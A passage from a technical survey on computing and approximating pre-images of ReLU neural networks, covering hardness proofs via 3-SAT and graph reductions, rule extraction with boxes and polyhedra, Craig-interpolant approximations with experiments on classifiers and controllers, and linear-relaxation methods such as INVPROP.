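The pre-image also contains exactly as many points as the formula has solutions, and counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula is a standard #P-hard problem. A computer stores each coordinate with limited precision, so the possible inputs form a finite grid and can be counted. For this network, any grid that includes 0 and 1 in every coordinate gives the same count, because every point in the pre-image has only 0s and 1s as coordinates. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* also treats the input space as a grid at machine precision, and it attributes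 the #P-hardness of computing pre-images to a 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues.

### Measuring the volume counts solutions

Isolated points have no volume, so the network above says nothing yet about volumes. Widening the target changes this. Let the network output the sum of the |xi − 1/2| and the m clause terms separately, and replace the exact conditions with

- |x1 − 1/2| + … + |xn − 1/2| ≥ n/2 − 0.1, and
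- every clause term is at most 1/2.

If di is the distance from xi to the nearer of 0 and 1, then |xi − 1/2| = 1/2 − di, and the condition on the sum becomes d1 + … + dn ≤ 0.1. The points that satisfy it form a small region at each of the 2ⁿ corners of the box. With two inputs, each region is a triangle with two sides of length 0.1. With n inputs, it is a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, with volume 0.1ⁿ/n!.

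The clause conditions then keep or discard each simplex as a whole. If a corner satisfies a clause of three different variables, the literals add up to at least 1 at the corner and to at least 0.9 anywhere in its simplex, so the clause term is at most 0.1. If the corner violates the clause, the literals add up to at most 0.1 in its simplex, and the clause term is at least 0.9. The limit of 1/2 lies between the two. The volume of the pre-image is therefore

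(number of solutions) × 0.1ⁿ/n!.

For "x1 or x2" the four corners give:

| Corner | Clause term in its triangle | Part of the pre-image? | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | yes | 0.005 |
| (1, 0) | at most 0.1 | yes | 0.005 |
| (0, 1) | at most 0.1 | yes | 0.005 |
| (0, 0) | at least 0.9 | no | 0 |

The total is 0.015, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 3, the number of solutions. Any algorithm that measures the volume of a pre-image can be used to count the solutions of a formula in this way, without a grid, so measuring volume is #P-hard.

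### Guaranteed approximations are hard too

An efficient, sound method can guarantee to cover a fixed share of every pre-image with positive volume, even one part in a billion, only if every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. Suppose such a method is applied to the widened network. If the formula has no solution, the pre-image is empty, so the method must return the empty set. If the formula has a solution, the pre-image has positive volume, so the method must return a non-empty set. Checking whether the output is empty would therefore decide 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

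No efficient algorithm is expected for over-approximations with a guaranteed approximation ratio either. If the over-approximation's volume is guaranteed to be at most, say, a million times that of the pre-image, then it is 0 when the formula is unsatisfiable and positive when it is satisfiable. If the over-approximation is a list of polytopes, solving a linear program for each polytope determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

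*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* formally defines the task as finding disjoint polytopes inside the pre-image that cover at least a given fraction c of its volume. It points out that sound methods such as PREMAP have no theoretical bound on their coverage and must estimate it by sampling while they run. The argument from 3-SAT shows that better engineering won't produce an efficient method with such a bound for all networks.

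The same obstacle affects forward bounds. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because the approximation would have to tell zero from a small positive number.

Sampling avoids the difficulty by allowing an additive error. For any network, about 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of the domain that belongs to the pre-image to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. This accuracy does not help with the 3-SAT network, where an estimate of "between 0 and 1 per cent" is correct whether or not the formula is satisfiable. With 20 variables, a single solution contributes a volume of about 4 × 10⁻³⁹, and even a million solutions would give a total far too small for sampling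 to detect.

Randomness alone does not remove the obstacle if the algorithm must still cover a given share of the pre-image. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* defines a relaxed task in which the algorithm may fail with a small probability and the returned set may contain a small fraction of wrong inputs, but the set must still cover a share c of the pre-image. Given the widened network of a satisfiable formula, an algorithm for this task would return a set of mostly points near solutions. Drawing a few points from this set and rounding their coordinates to 0 or 1 would reveal a satisfying assignment. The paper's method avoids this obstacle by leaving out regions that it cannot resolve at a chosen precision.

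All these arguments rely on pre-images that occupy a tiny part of the domain. They do not show how hard it is to cover half of a pre-image that fills, say, a tenth of the domain. Many practical targets, such as "turn left", have pre-images of that size.

### A flawed proof and its repair

Reachability for ReLU networks is the problem of deciding whether some allowed input leads to an allowed output, or in other words, whether a restricted pre-image is non-empty. Katz and colleagues gave the first hardness proof for this problem in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. They claimed that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange agree with the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

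The proof of NP-hardness also went through 3-SAT, but it used a different test to force the inputs towards 0 and 1:

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with ε a small constant.

z lies between 0 and ε for every x between 0 and 1, not only for x within ε of 0 or 1, as Katz and colleagues held. At x = 1/2, for example, z is 0. So if every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network accepts the clause. The network's pre-image would therefore be non-empty for every formula, satisfiable or not. Katz and colleagues corrected this in a longer version of their paper, and Sälzer and Lange give another correction, which uses the term |xi − 1/2|.

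The original proof of membership in NP was incomplete. Its method was to guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. This only works if the input has a reasonably short description, and a real number may need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, solving a linear program shows whether a suitable input exists. If one does, a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees one with a polynomial number of digits, so guessing an input also works.

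Their repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that reachability reduces to linear programming when every activation function is the identity. With ReLU neurons, each activation pattern needs only one linear program, so Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, however many inputs and identity neurons the network has.

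Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. It also remains NP-hard if each neuron receives at most two non-zero inputs. Hardness also extends beyond box-shaped domains. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that, for any fixed domain containing a small ball and any fixed threshold t, deciding whether the output stays at or below t on the domain is coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer and one output.

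Their proof uses a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The question is whether one can divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and computes

f(x) = sum over all edges of (weight of the edge) × |xi − xj|.

If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, |xi − xj| is 1 for edges between the groups and 0 for all other edges, so f is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive at some input of 0s and 1s. Multiplying all inputs by a small positive number multiplies f by the same number, so restricting the inputs to a small ball around the origin does not make the search easier.

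### Inverting a single output: one layer against several

The pre-image of a single output point under one ReLU layer is easy to compute. Suppose the layer computes y = ReLU(Wx + b) and we know y. Each coordinate of Wx + b must equal the corresponding coordinate of y if that coordinate is positive, and must be at most 0 if it is 0. These constraints are linear, so the pre-image is one polyhedron, and a linear program finds a point in it or shows that it is empty. We don't need to enumerate sign patterns, because y determines which neurons are on.

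In the example network, the hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). If these values are 1 and 0, then x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so the pre-image inside the square is the line segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The output layer adds the two values. If we know only that the output is 1, the values could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.7, and each pair has its own pre-image. The pre-images of all such pairs together form three connected segments, one for each activation pattern that can produce the output 1, because the output alone does not determine which neurons were active.

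Recovering this information is as hard as 3-SAT when there are many neurons. Sälzer and Lange's reduction uses a network with only one hidden layer and an output layer, and its target is the single number n/2. Inverting a single output is therefore easy for one ReLU layer but NP-hard once another layer follows. Lei and colleagues drew the same contrast between one layer and several in a 2019 paper on inverting generative models.

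Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding whether even a single layer is injective is coNP-complete. A linear program can compute the pre-image of any given point, but checking that no two inputs share an output means searching through the activation patterns. The layer is injective exactly when, for every pattern that occurs on a full-dimensional region, the outputs of the active neurons determine the input.

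Surjectivity, the opposite requirement, means that every output value has a non-empty pre-image. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that deciding surjectivity is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Such a network is surjective exactly when, with its constants removed, it takes both a positive and a negative value, and finding a positive value is the graph problem above.

### Few inputs, few layers, narrow layers

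The reductions from 3-SAT and from graphs use one input per variable or node, so the number of inputs grows with the problem. A network with few inputs has far fewer linear regions, and Froese and colleagues use this in an algorithm that also works for deeper networks. A network with n inputs and k hidden layers of w neurons each has at most about w^(kn) regions. The algorithm enumerates them layer by layer and solves a linear program on each to decide whether a restricted pre-image is empty.

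If n and k are both fixed, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, but the degree of the polynomial grows with n and k.

A better algorithm might confine the exponential part of its running time to n, taking, for example, 2ⁿ times a fixed power of the network's size. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, and deciding whether one layer is injective is such a problem. Froese, Grillo and Skutella's algorithm searches for a region where the active neurons fail to determine the input. At each step, it identifies at most n + 1 neurons, at least one of which must be active in the region it is looking for, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds independent information about the input, so n choices determine it. The search therefore has at most about (n + 1)ⁿ branches, or 7,776 for five inputs, regardless of the number of neurons.

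Deciding whether a pre-image is empty is not fixed-parameter tractable in this sense, under standard assumptions. Froese and colleagues prove it with a reduction from a problem about coloured graphs. The nodes of a graph have n different colours, and one has to find n nodes, one of each colour, such that every two of them are joined by an edge. The network needs only one input per colour, however large the graph is:

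1. Give every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 have this property.
2. For each colour, add a function of the corresponding input that is 0 almost everywhere and rises to 1 in a narrow spike at the number of each node of this colour. Three ReLU neurons make one spike.
3. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike at the sum of the two numbers for every edge between these colours. Because the sums are all different, each spike belongs to one edge only.
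4. Add everything up.

With three colours, there are three functions for the nodes and three for the pairs. The output reaches 6 if the three nodes exist and never exceeds 5 if they don't. The straightforward way to solve the graph problem is to try all combinations of nodes, which takes time proportional to the graph's size raised to a power that grows in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, implies that no algorithm is much faster. The exponent in the region-counting algorithm must therefore also grow in proportion to n.

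The problem also remains hard if only the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with one input, if the number of layers can grow. Their network treats the input as a string of digits. The first layer extracts the leading digit, and each following layer subtracts the digit just extracted and extracts the next. Each digit gives the value of one variable in a logical formula, which the remaining layers evaluate. A single real number can therefore encode a whole assignment, provided the network has enough layers to decode it.

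Surjectivity, by contrast, can be decided with two evaluations if the network has a single input. The network is surjective exactly when, with all its constants removed, its outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs. With two inputs and unlimited depth, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard.

Limiting the width of a network does not by itself make verification tractable. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) treats width as the number of values that a program can keep in memory at once. It identifies the width at which verification becomes intractable, which is extremely small.

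### Do the hardness results apply to trained networks?

All the theorems above concern the worst case. A trained network might be far from it, since nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT formula. For example, Vincent and Schwager's program took about half a minute at most to check a collision avoidance network with 300 neurons.

One version of this objection is that the hard networks depend on exact coincidences. In the reduction from 3-SAT, the output must equal n/2 exactly, and the smallest change to the weights can move the maximum above or below it. Trained weights are never so precisely aligned. If hardness depended on such alignment, adding a little random noise to the weights would remove the hardness.

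*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model in which an adversary chooses the network and then every weight and constant receives independent random noise. The network again encodes a 3-SAT formula, with four neurons per clause. Three of them add 1/3 to the output for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true literal beyond the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than the assignment obtained by rounding them, so the largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together.

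The noise could still hide the difference between m true clauses and m − 1. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which at most 90 per cent of the clauses can be true together. The largest output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of about 0.017m on either side. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so for long formulas the noise almost never changes the answer, and the probability that it does is at most e^(−m/8).

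So no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe. This result deserves more caution than the older theorems because it comes from a technical report by a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. However, the central identity is easy to check by hand, and Soltanalian also compared it with an independent solver's results on 18 random formulas.

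The theorem shows that hardness doesn't need exact coincidences, but Soltanalian acknowledges that it doesn't establish hardness for trained networks. The adversary still chooses the network, and the noise only perturbs it slightly. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions of their theorems, but this doesn't establish hardness for trained networks either. Trained networks usually have positive, negative and zero weights, which only places them in a class that contains hard networks.

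There is reason to expect trained networks to be easier in some respects. Froese, Grillo and Skutella make arbitrarily small domains hard by choosing the constants so that every neuron switches at the same point inside the domain. There is no obvious reason why training would produce this arrangement. Usually only a few neurons can switch within a small domain, and these are called unstable. An algorithm has to try both signs only for the unstable neurons, so if there are u of them, it can decide whether the restricted pre-image is empty by solving at most 2^u linear programs. For ten unstable neurons, that is at most 1,024, even if the network has thousands of neurons.

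Soltanalian notes that his theorem does not rule out efficient algorithms in some cases, including networks with few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs, special architectures, or large safety margins that result from training. Whether a network falls into one of these cases depends on the input domain as well as the weights. An image classifier may have few unstable neurons around one photograph but thousands over the space of all images, so computing a pre-image over the whole input domain is the less favourable case.

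## Working backwards one layer at a time

No efficient method can be tight for every network, but a method can still work well on some. The oldest approximate methods go backwards through the layers like the exact algorithm, but at each layer they replace the exact set with a simpler one that contains it, and pass only that simpler set to the layer before. This keeps the polyhedra from multiplying at every layer.

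The result is a true over-approximation because containment carries over from one layer to the next. If a set contains all the values that the last layer maps into the target, its pre-image under the previous layer contains all the values that the last two layers together map into the target. Errors in the approximation also carry over to earlier layers.

In the example network, let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the two ReLU neurons, and let the target be y ≤ 1. The last layer requires h1 + h2 ≤ 1, and since neither value is negative, the exact set at the hidden layer is a triangle. The smallest box around it is the set where h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1. This box also contains the point (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Its pre-image is the part of the input square where x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1, which has an area of 3, while the true pre-image has an area of 2.75. The smallest box around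 this larger set is the whole input square, which rules out no inputs. A single box around the exact pre-image would have been the set x1 ≤ 1/2, with an area of 3. The second box is larger because it must include the input (1, 0), which is in the set only because of the first box.

An extra point at a hidden layer matters only if some input produces it. Several of the methods below therefore start by computing which values each layer can take.

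### Rules made of boxes and polyhedra

These methods began in the 1990s with rule extraction, which aimed to explain a trained network by turning it into if-then rules that people could read. A rule such as "if the input lies in region R, the class is C" is true of the network exactly when R is an under-approximation of the pre-image of C.

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun assigns every neuron a validity interval, within which its output must lie. The networks use the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because it always increases, an interval for a neuron's output translates into an interval for its input. That input is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the intervals of two neighbouring layers form a system of linear inequalities. Linear programs then tighten the intervals one end point at a time,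 first those of the later layer (the forward phase) and then those of the earlier layer (the backward phase). Both phases run repeatedly through all the layers. If an interval becomes empty, no input satisfies all the constraints.

To prove a rule, we assume that its conclusion is false and look for such a contradiction. The procedure also works for ReLU, so we can apply it to the example network with the rule "if x1 ≤ 0.2 and x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the output is below 1". Suppose the output is at least 1. In this region x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at most 0.7, so h1 and h2 are too. Since h1 and h2 add up to at least 1, each must be at least 0.3. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.3, and adding the two inequalities gives x1 ≥ 0.3, which contradicts x1 ≤ 0.2. With the forward phase alone, we could only have shown that the output is at most 1.4.

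The intervals can only shrink, so the procedure converges. Maire (2000) proved in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* that one run is enough for a network with a single layer of weights, and that with more layers the procedure converges exponentially fast on average. When Forets and Schilling repeated one of Thrun's experiments with a small network that imitates "exclusive or", the intervals in one of five scenarios became empty after the first round.

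Thrun finds rules by starting from a training example. A single point is trivially a correct rule, and the program gradually enlarges it into a box for as long as it can prove the larger rule. The main test was a robot arm mounted on a table. A network with five hidden neurons had learned to predict the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles, and the rules had to separate safe positions from those where the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1 per cent of all joint configurations.

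Covering the rest took far more rules:

| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, and boxes near it have to be small, so no finite number of boxes covers everything. Boxes can fit much better on other problems. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) also worked backwards with intervals to extract boxes, on four databases. In one case a single rule covered 86 per cent of the network's output, and in others 64 rules covered all of it.

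Thrun also points out that linear programming treats the layers of weights independently, which leaves the intervals wider than necessary and can prevent the program from recognising a correct rule. A polyhedron can express relations between neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ 1, that separate intervals cannot.

In *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, Maire (1999) sends unions of polyhedra back through the network. In the abstract, he calls rule extraction an inversion problem and claims that the rules can match the network as closely as one likes. Since the sigmoid has no affine pieces, the method replaces it with a piecewise-affine approximation. A closer match needs more pieces, and the number of polyhedra grows quickly as pieces are added. With ten pieces per neuron, a single layer of five neurons can produce 100,000 polyhedra. In 2003, Breutel and Maire added an approximation step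 to make the method scale better. According to Forets and Schilling, this step relies on nonlinear optimisation.

These methods do not cover ReLU because they assume bounded inputs or activations, or activation functions that reach every value. No finite box contains the half-line that ReLU maps to 0, so when Forets and Schilling tried boxes on a network with two inputs, they used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of turning them into 0. Boxes were about 100 times faster than the exact algorithm, but the result was visibly coarser. For an under-approximation, they suggest keeping only one of the polyhedra at each layer. If the chosen polyhedron has an empty pre-image, the search has to go back and try another.

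### Separating the pre-image from sampled points

Boxes fix the shape of the simpler set in advance. Dathathri and colleagues instead let sampled points determine how detailed the set has to be, using a tool from logic. Suppose that two formulas A and B cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant of A and B is a formula I such that

- A implies I,
- I and B cannot both be true, and
- I contains only variables that occur in both A and B.

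Craig's interpolation theorem guarantees that such a formula exists. If A and B describe sets of points, I describes a set that contains all of A and none of B, and it may be much simpler than either.

To over-approximate the pre-image of a target S, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Sample some inputs, at random or from the training data, and keep those whose outputs lie outside S. Record the values that they produce at every layer.
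2. Start at the last layer and set O = S.
3. Let p stand for the input of the current layer. Formula A states that the layer maps p into O.
4. Formula B states that p is one of the values that the sampled points produce at this place in the network.
5. Compute an interpolant I of A and B. This is the new O. Move one layer back and repeat from step 3 until p is the input of the network itself.

A and B must contradict each other at every layer for the interpolant to exist. They do at the last layer, because the outputs of the sampled points lie outside S. The interpolant then excludes the values of the sampled points at that layer. One layer back, A would require the layer to map some sampled value into O, but the layer maps it to the sample's next value, which O excludes. The same argument applies at each earlier layer, back to the input.

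The result is an over-approximation because A implies I at every layer. Formula A also involves the layer's outputs, and the third property of interpolants keeps these out of I, so that I describes a set of layer inputs.

None of this depends on the choice of sample points. Without samples, the set of all inputs would be a valid interpolant, which is sound but useless. Sampling forces the algorithm to exclude at least the sampled points, but the theorem does not constrain the points between them, so there is no guaranteed approximation ratio.

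Consider the example network with the target y ≥ 1 and three sampled inputs, (0, 0), (0.4, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose outputs are 0, 0.8 and 0. For the last layer, the interpolant can simply be h1 + h2 ≥ 1. For the first layer, one possible interpolant is

x1 + x2 ≥ 1/2 or x1 − x2 ≥ 1/2.

If two ReLU outputs add up to at least 1, one of them must be at least 1/2, so the whole pre-image satisfies this formula, and none of the three samples does. The exact pre-image needs three polytopes, while this over-approximation is a union of two half-spaces. Its approximation ratio inside the square is 1.6. Another sample at (0, 0.8), where the output is 0.8, would rule out this interpolant, and the algorithm would have to find a new one.

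To under-approximate the pre-image of S, Dathathri and colleagues apply the same algorithm to the complement of S, using sampled points whose outputs lie inside S. The resulting set contains every input whose output lies outside S, so all inputs not in this set have outputs in S.

Albarghouthi and McMillan published the algorithm for finding interpolants in 2013. It takes a few small polytopes from A and from B and looks for half-spaces that separate them. A solver then checks whether the resulting formula holds for all of A and excludes all of B. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the collection and tries again. Dathathri and colleagues chose this algorithm because it favours simple interpolants. They expect simple formulas to describe the task the network has learned, whereas complicated ones may only fit the samples.

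Checking that A implies I takes the most computation. Dathathri and colleagues build a small network, made of the layer followed by max-pooling layers, that has a positive output only if there is a counterexample. They then use an existing verifier for piecewise-linear networks to check whether the output can be positive. To shorten the search, they first use a linear relaxation to compute lower and upper limits for every neuron, and then separate A from B only within these limits.

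### Experiments with classifiers and controllers

Dathathri and colleagues first tested their method on a network trained to classify points in the plane by quadrant. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each, and it classified 99.65 per cent of new points correctly. They approximated the set of inputs that the network assigns to the third quadrant. They obtained an over-approximation consisting of five polytopes from 150 points outside this set, and an under-approximation consisting of two polytopes from 50 points inside it.

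The two approximations lie close together, and both show mistakes near the border between the third and fourth quadrants. These mistakes are certain to be real, even though both sets are approximate, because the algorithm proves each containment.

To measure how close the under- and over-approximations are, Dathathri and colleagues used them to answer 50 robustness questions about a larger classifier for the same task, with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each question was whether the network gives the same answer for all inputs that differ from a given point in the third quadrant by at most 0.5 in each coordinate. The answer is yes if this box of inputs lies inside the under-approximation, and no if part of it lies outside the over-approximation. Otherwise the question remains undecided, which happened only once. Checking all 50 questions took 1.4 seconds, not counting the time for computing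 the approximations. Dathathri and colleagues recommend direct verification if one has only a few simple questions of this kind.

The next test was the cart-pole controller, a network with two hidden layers. Computing the over-approximations for "left" and "right" took less than five minutes each. Each over-approximation is a union of two half-spaces, so its complement, which under-approximates the pre-image of the other action, is a single polytope. The pole's angle has the largest coefficient in both inequalities for "left". The inequalities make intuitive sense, since the controller pushes left when the pole leans to the negative side and tends to push right when the cart is left of the centre.

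When Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with a controller based on the over-approximation for "left", it matched the network's perfect score of 200. They conclude that the approximation closely matches the exact pre-image. The score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because different controllers can balance a pole equally well, and a successful controller visits only a small part of the state space. The score does show that two inequalities are enough for the task.

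The approximations also made it possible to prove a property of the cart and the network together. If the position, velocity, angle and angular velocity are all between −0.1 and 0.1, the angular velocity will be between −0.5 and 0.5 after the next step. A solver that can handle the sines and cosines in the equations of motion proved this in 0.124 seconds. The proof used the over-approximations because they cover every action that the network might take in a given state. With a limit of 0.3 the claim is false, and the solver found a state from which the angular velocity reaches 0.31. To find it, the solver used the under-approximations, because inside them the network is certain to take the action in question.

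In the last experiment, Dathathri and colleagues built a safety monitor for a simulated swimming robot with three segments. The network receives eight numbers describing the robot's state and sets the torques of two joints. The monitor receives each of these numbers with an error of up to 0.1, and has to raise an alarm if the true state could lead to torques that add up to 1 or more in absolute value. Dathathri and colleagues computed an over-approximation of the set of all states that lead to such torques. The monitor then only has to check whether this over-approximation overlaps with the box of possible true states around the observation. This took an average of 0.14 seconds per observation over 50 observations.

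The monitor never misses a dangerous state within the range considered, but it may raise false alarms, and the paper doesn't report how often. Each check takes 0.14 seconds, so the monitor can examine only about seven observations per second, although Dathathri and colleagues note that checking the polytopes in parallel would make it faster.

### Why wide layers defeat the method

All these networks were small. To see how the running time grows, Dathathri and colleagues computed under-approximations for quadrant classifiers with two to four hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons. The times stayed below 3,000 seconds, but they grew almost linearly with the number of layers and exponentially with the number of neurons per layer.

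In the worst case, a solver that checks one layer at a time has to go through all 2ⁿ sign patterns of each layer with n neurons. For k layers, the total grows like k × 2ⁿ, whereas the exact algorithm may have to check 2^(kn) combinations. For four layers of 20 neurons, that is about 4 million patterns instead of 10²⁴. But a single layer of 64 neurons, which is common even in small controllers, already has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns.

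A better solver would not remove this limit in general. Sälzer and Lange's 3-SAT network has only one hidden layer, so the step back through that layer contains the entire problem. Dathathri and colleagues mention approximating groups of neurons instead of whole layers. This would reduce the computation needed for each check but add steps at which errors can accumulate.

Later methods avoid the exact check by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds, so they do not have to go through each layer's sign patterns. The method Kotha and colleagues published in 2023 also addresses the weakness Thrun noticed. It tightens the limits on each neuron using information from all the layers, including the condition on the output. It repeats this several times because a tighter limit in one layer can improve the limits in all the others.

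## Enclosing the pre-image with linear bounds

A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above, so that only linear inequalities remain. The resulting over-approximation can be much larger than the pre-image.

### Two lines for every unstable neuron

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. A neuron that is always on or always off is already linear. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

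αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound is the chord joining the graph's end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord. The lower bound is the line αz through the origin, with α between 0 and 1. For positive z, αz is at most z because α is at most 1, and for negative z, αz is at most 0 because α is not negative. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives a similar lower bound for the absolute value |z|, where α can take any value between −1 and 1.

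The chord is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For the range [−2, 2] the gap is 1, and for [−0.1, 2] it is less than 0.1. Tightening the bounds l and u on a neuron's input therefore tightens the relaxation.

To bound a whole network, one works backwards from the output, as Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei describe in *DRIP* (2022). The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound on the output, we replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and we repeat the step until only the network's inputs are left:

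f(x) ≤ aᵀx + b for every x in the domain.

If the target is y ≥ t, every input in the restricted pre-image must satisfy aᵀx + b ≥ t. This inequality defines a half-space that contains the restricted pre-image. If the target has several inequalities, each one gives a half-space.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) uses the same procedure to find the range of every neuron in the earlier layers, applying it once for the upper limit and once for the lower. The largest value of aᵀx + b in a box can be found without a solver by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

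In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

For the target y ≥ 1, this means x1 ≥ −1, which holds on the whole square, so the enclosure excludes nothing even though the pre-image covers less than a third of the square. For the target y ≥ 1.5, it means x1 ≥ −0.5, which excludes a quarter of the square, but the smallest x1 in this pre-image is 0.5, at the points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1).

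The target y ≤ 1 calls for the lower lines instead. Every input in its pre-image satisfies

α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) ≤ 1

for every choice of α1 and α2 between 0 and 1. Setting both to 1 gives x1 ≤ 1/2, and setting one to 1 and the other to 0 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1 or x1 − x2 ≤ 1. These are exactly the three inequalities that define the pre-image of y ≤ 1. The same relaxation is therefore exact for y ≤ 1 and useless for y ≥ 1. The network is a convex function, and lines from below can touch the graph of a convex function, whereas chords run above it.

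### Repeating the relaxation on a smaller domain

For y ≥ 1.5, the first bound can be used to find a better one. Once we know that x1 ≥ −0.5, the inputs of both neurons must lie between −1.5 and 2. The new chords are lower, and they give f ≤ (4x1 + 6)/3.5. This is at least 1.5 only if x1 ≥ −0.1875, which narrows the ranges again:

| Round | Known at the start | Range of both neurons | New bound |
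|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≥ −1 | [−2, 2] | x1 ≥ −0.5 |
| 2 | x1 ≥ −0.5 | [−1.5, 2] | x1 ≥ −0.1875 |
| 3 | x1 ≥ −0.1875 | [−1.1875, 2] | x1 ≥ 0.008 |
| 4 | x1 ≥ 0.008 | [−0.992, 2] | x1 ≥ 0.130 |

Each round turns a bound a into 0.125 + 0.625a, so the bounds approach 1/3 but never pass it. Only the bound on x1 improves. The bounds on x2 cannot be tightened because the pre-image touches both the upper and lower edges of the square.

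For y ≥ 1, a round turns a into −0.25 + 0.75a. Starting from −1 this gives −1 again, and repetition never helps.

Everett and colleagues use this loop for systems that a neural network controls. They prove that each enclosure lies inside the previous one and still contains the whole pre-image. The example shows that the enclosures need not shrink to the pre-image, or even to the smallest half-space around it. In the pre-image of y ≥ 1.5, the neuron with input x1 − x2 is on at (1, 0) and off at (0.5, 1), so no correct range can make it stable, and some gap under the chord always remains. Tightening the enclosure further requires splitting the domain, which the next section explains.

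### INVPROP: moving the output constraint into the objective

INVPROP (short for "inverse propagation"), a method by Kotha and colleagues, encloses the pre-image with half-spaces in any chosen directions. If m is the minimum of cᵀx over the pre-image for a direction c, then the half-space cᵀx ≥ m contains the whole pre-image. So does cᵀx ≥ m′ for any m′ < m, so a lower bound on the minimum is enough. Two directions per coordinate give a box, and more directions bring the enclosure closer to the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the pre-image.

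Computing m exactly is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here they record which unstable neurons are on. Since this problem is NP-hard, Kotha and colleagues relax it to a linear program. The output h of an unstable neuron now only has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which describes a triangle around the graph of ReLU. A single linear program of this kind would be manageable. But INVPROP also needs new lower and upper limits for every neuron, many times over, and Kotha and colleagues consider a linear programming solver too slow for that.

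They use the program's dual instead, which gives a lower bound without a solver. For a target y ≥ t and any number γ ≥ 0,

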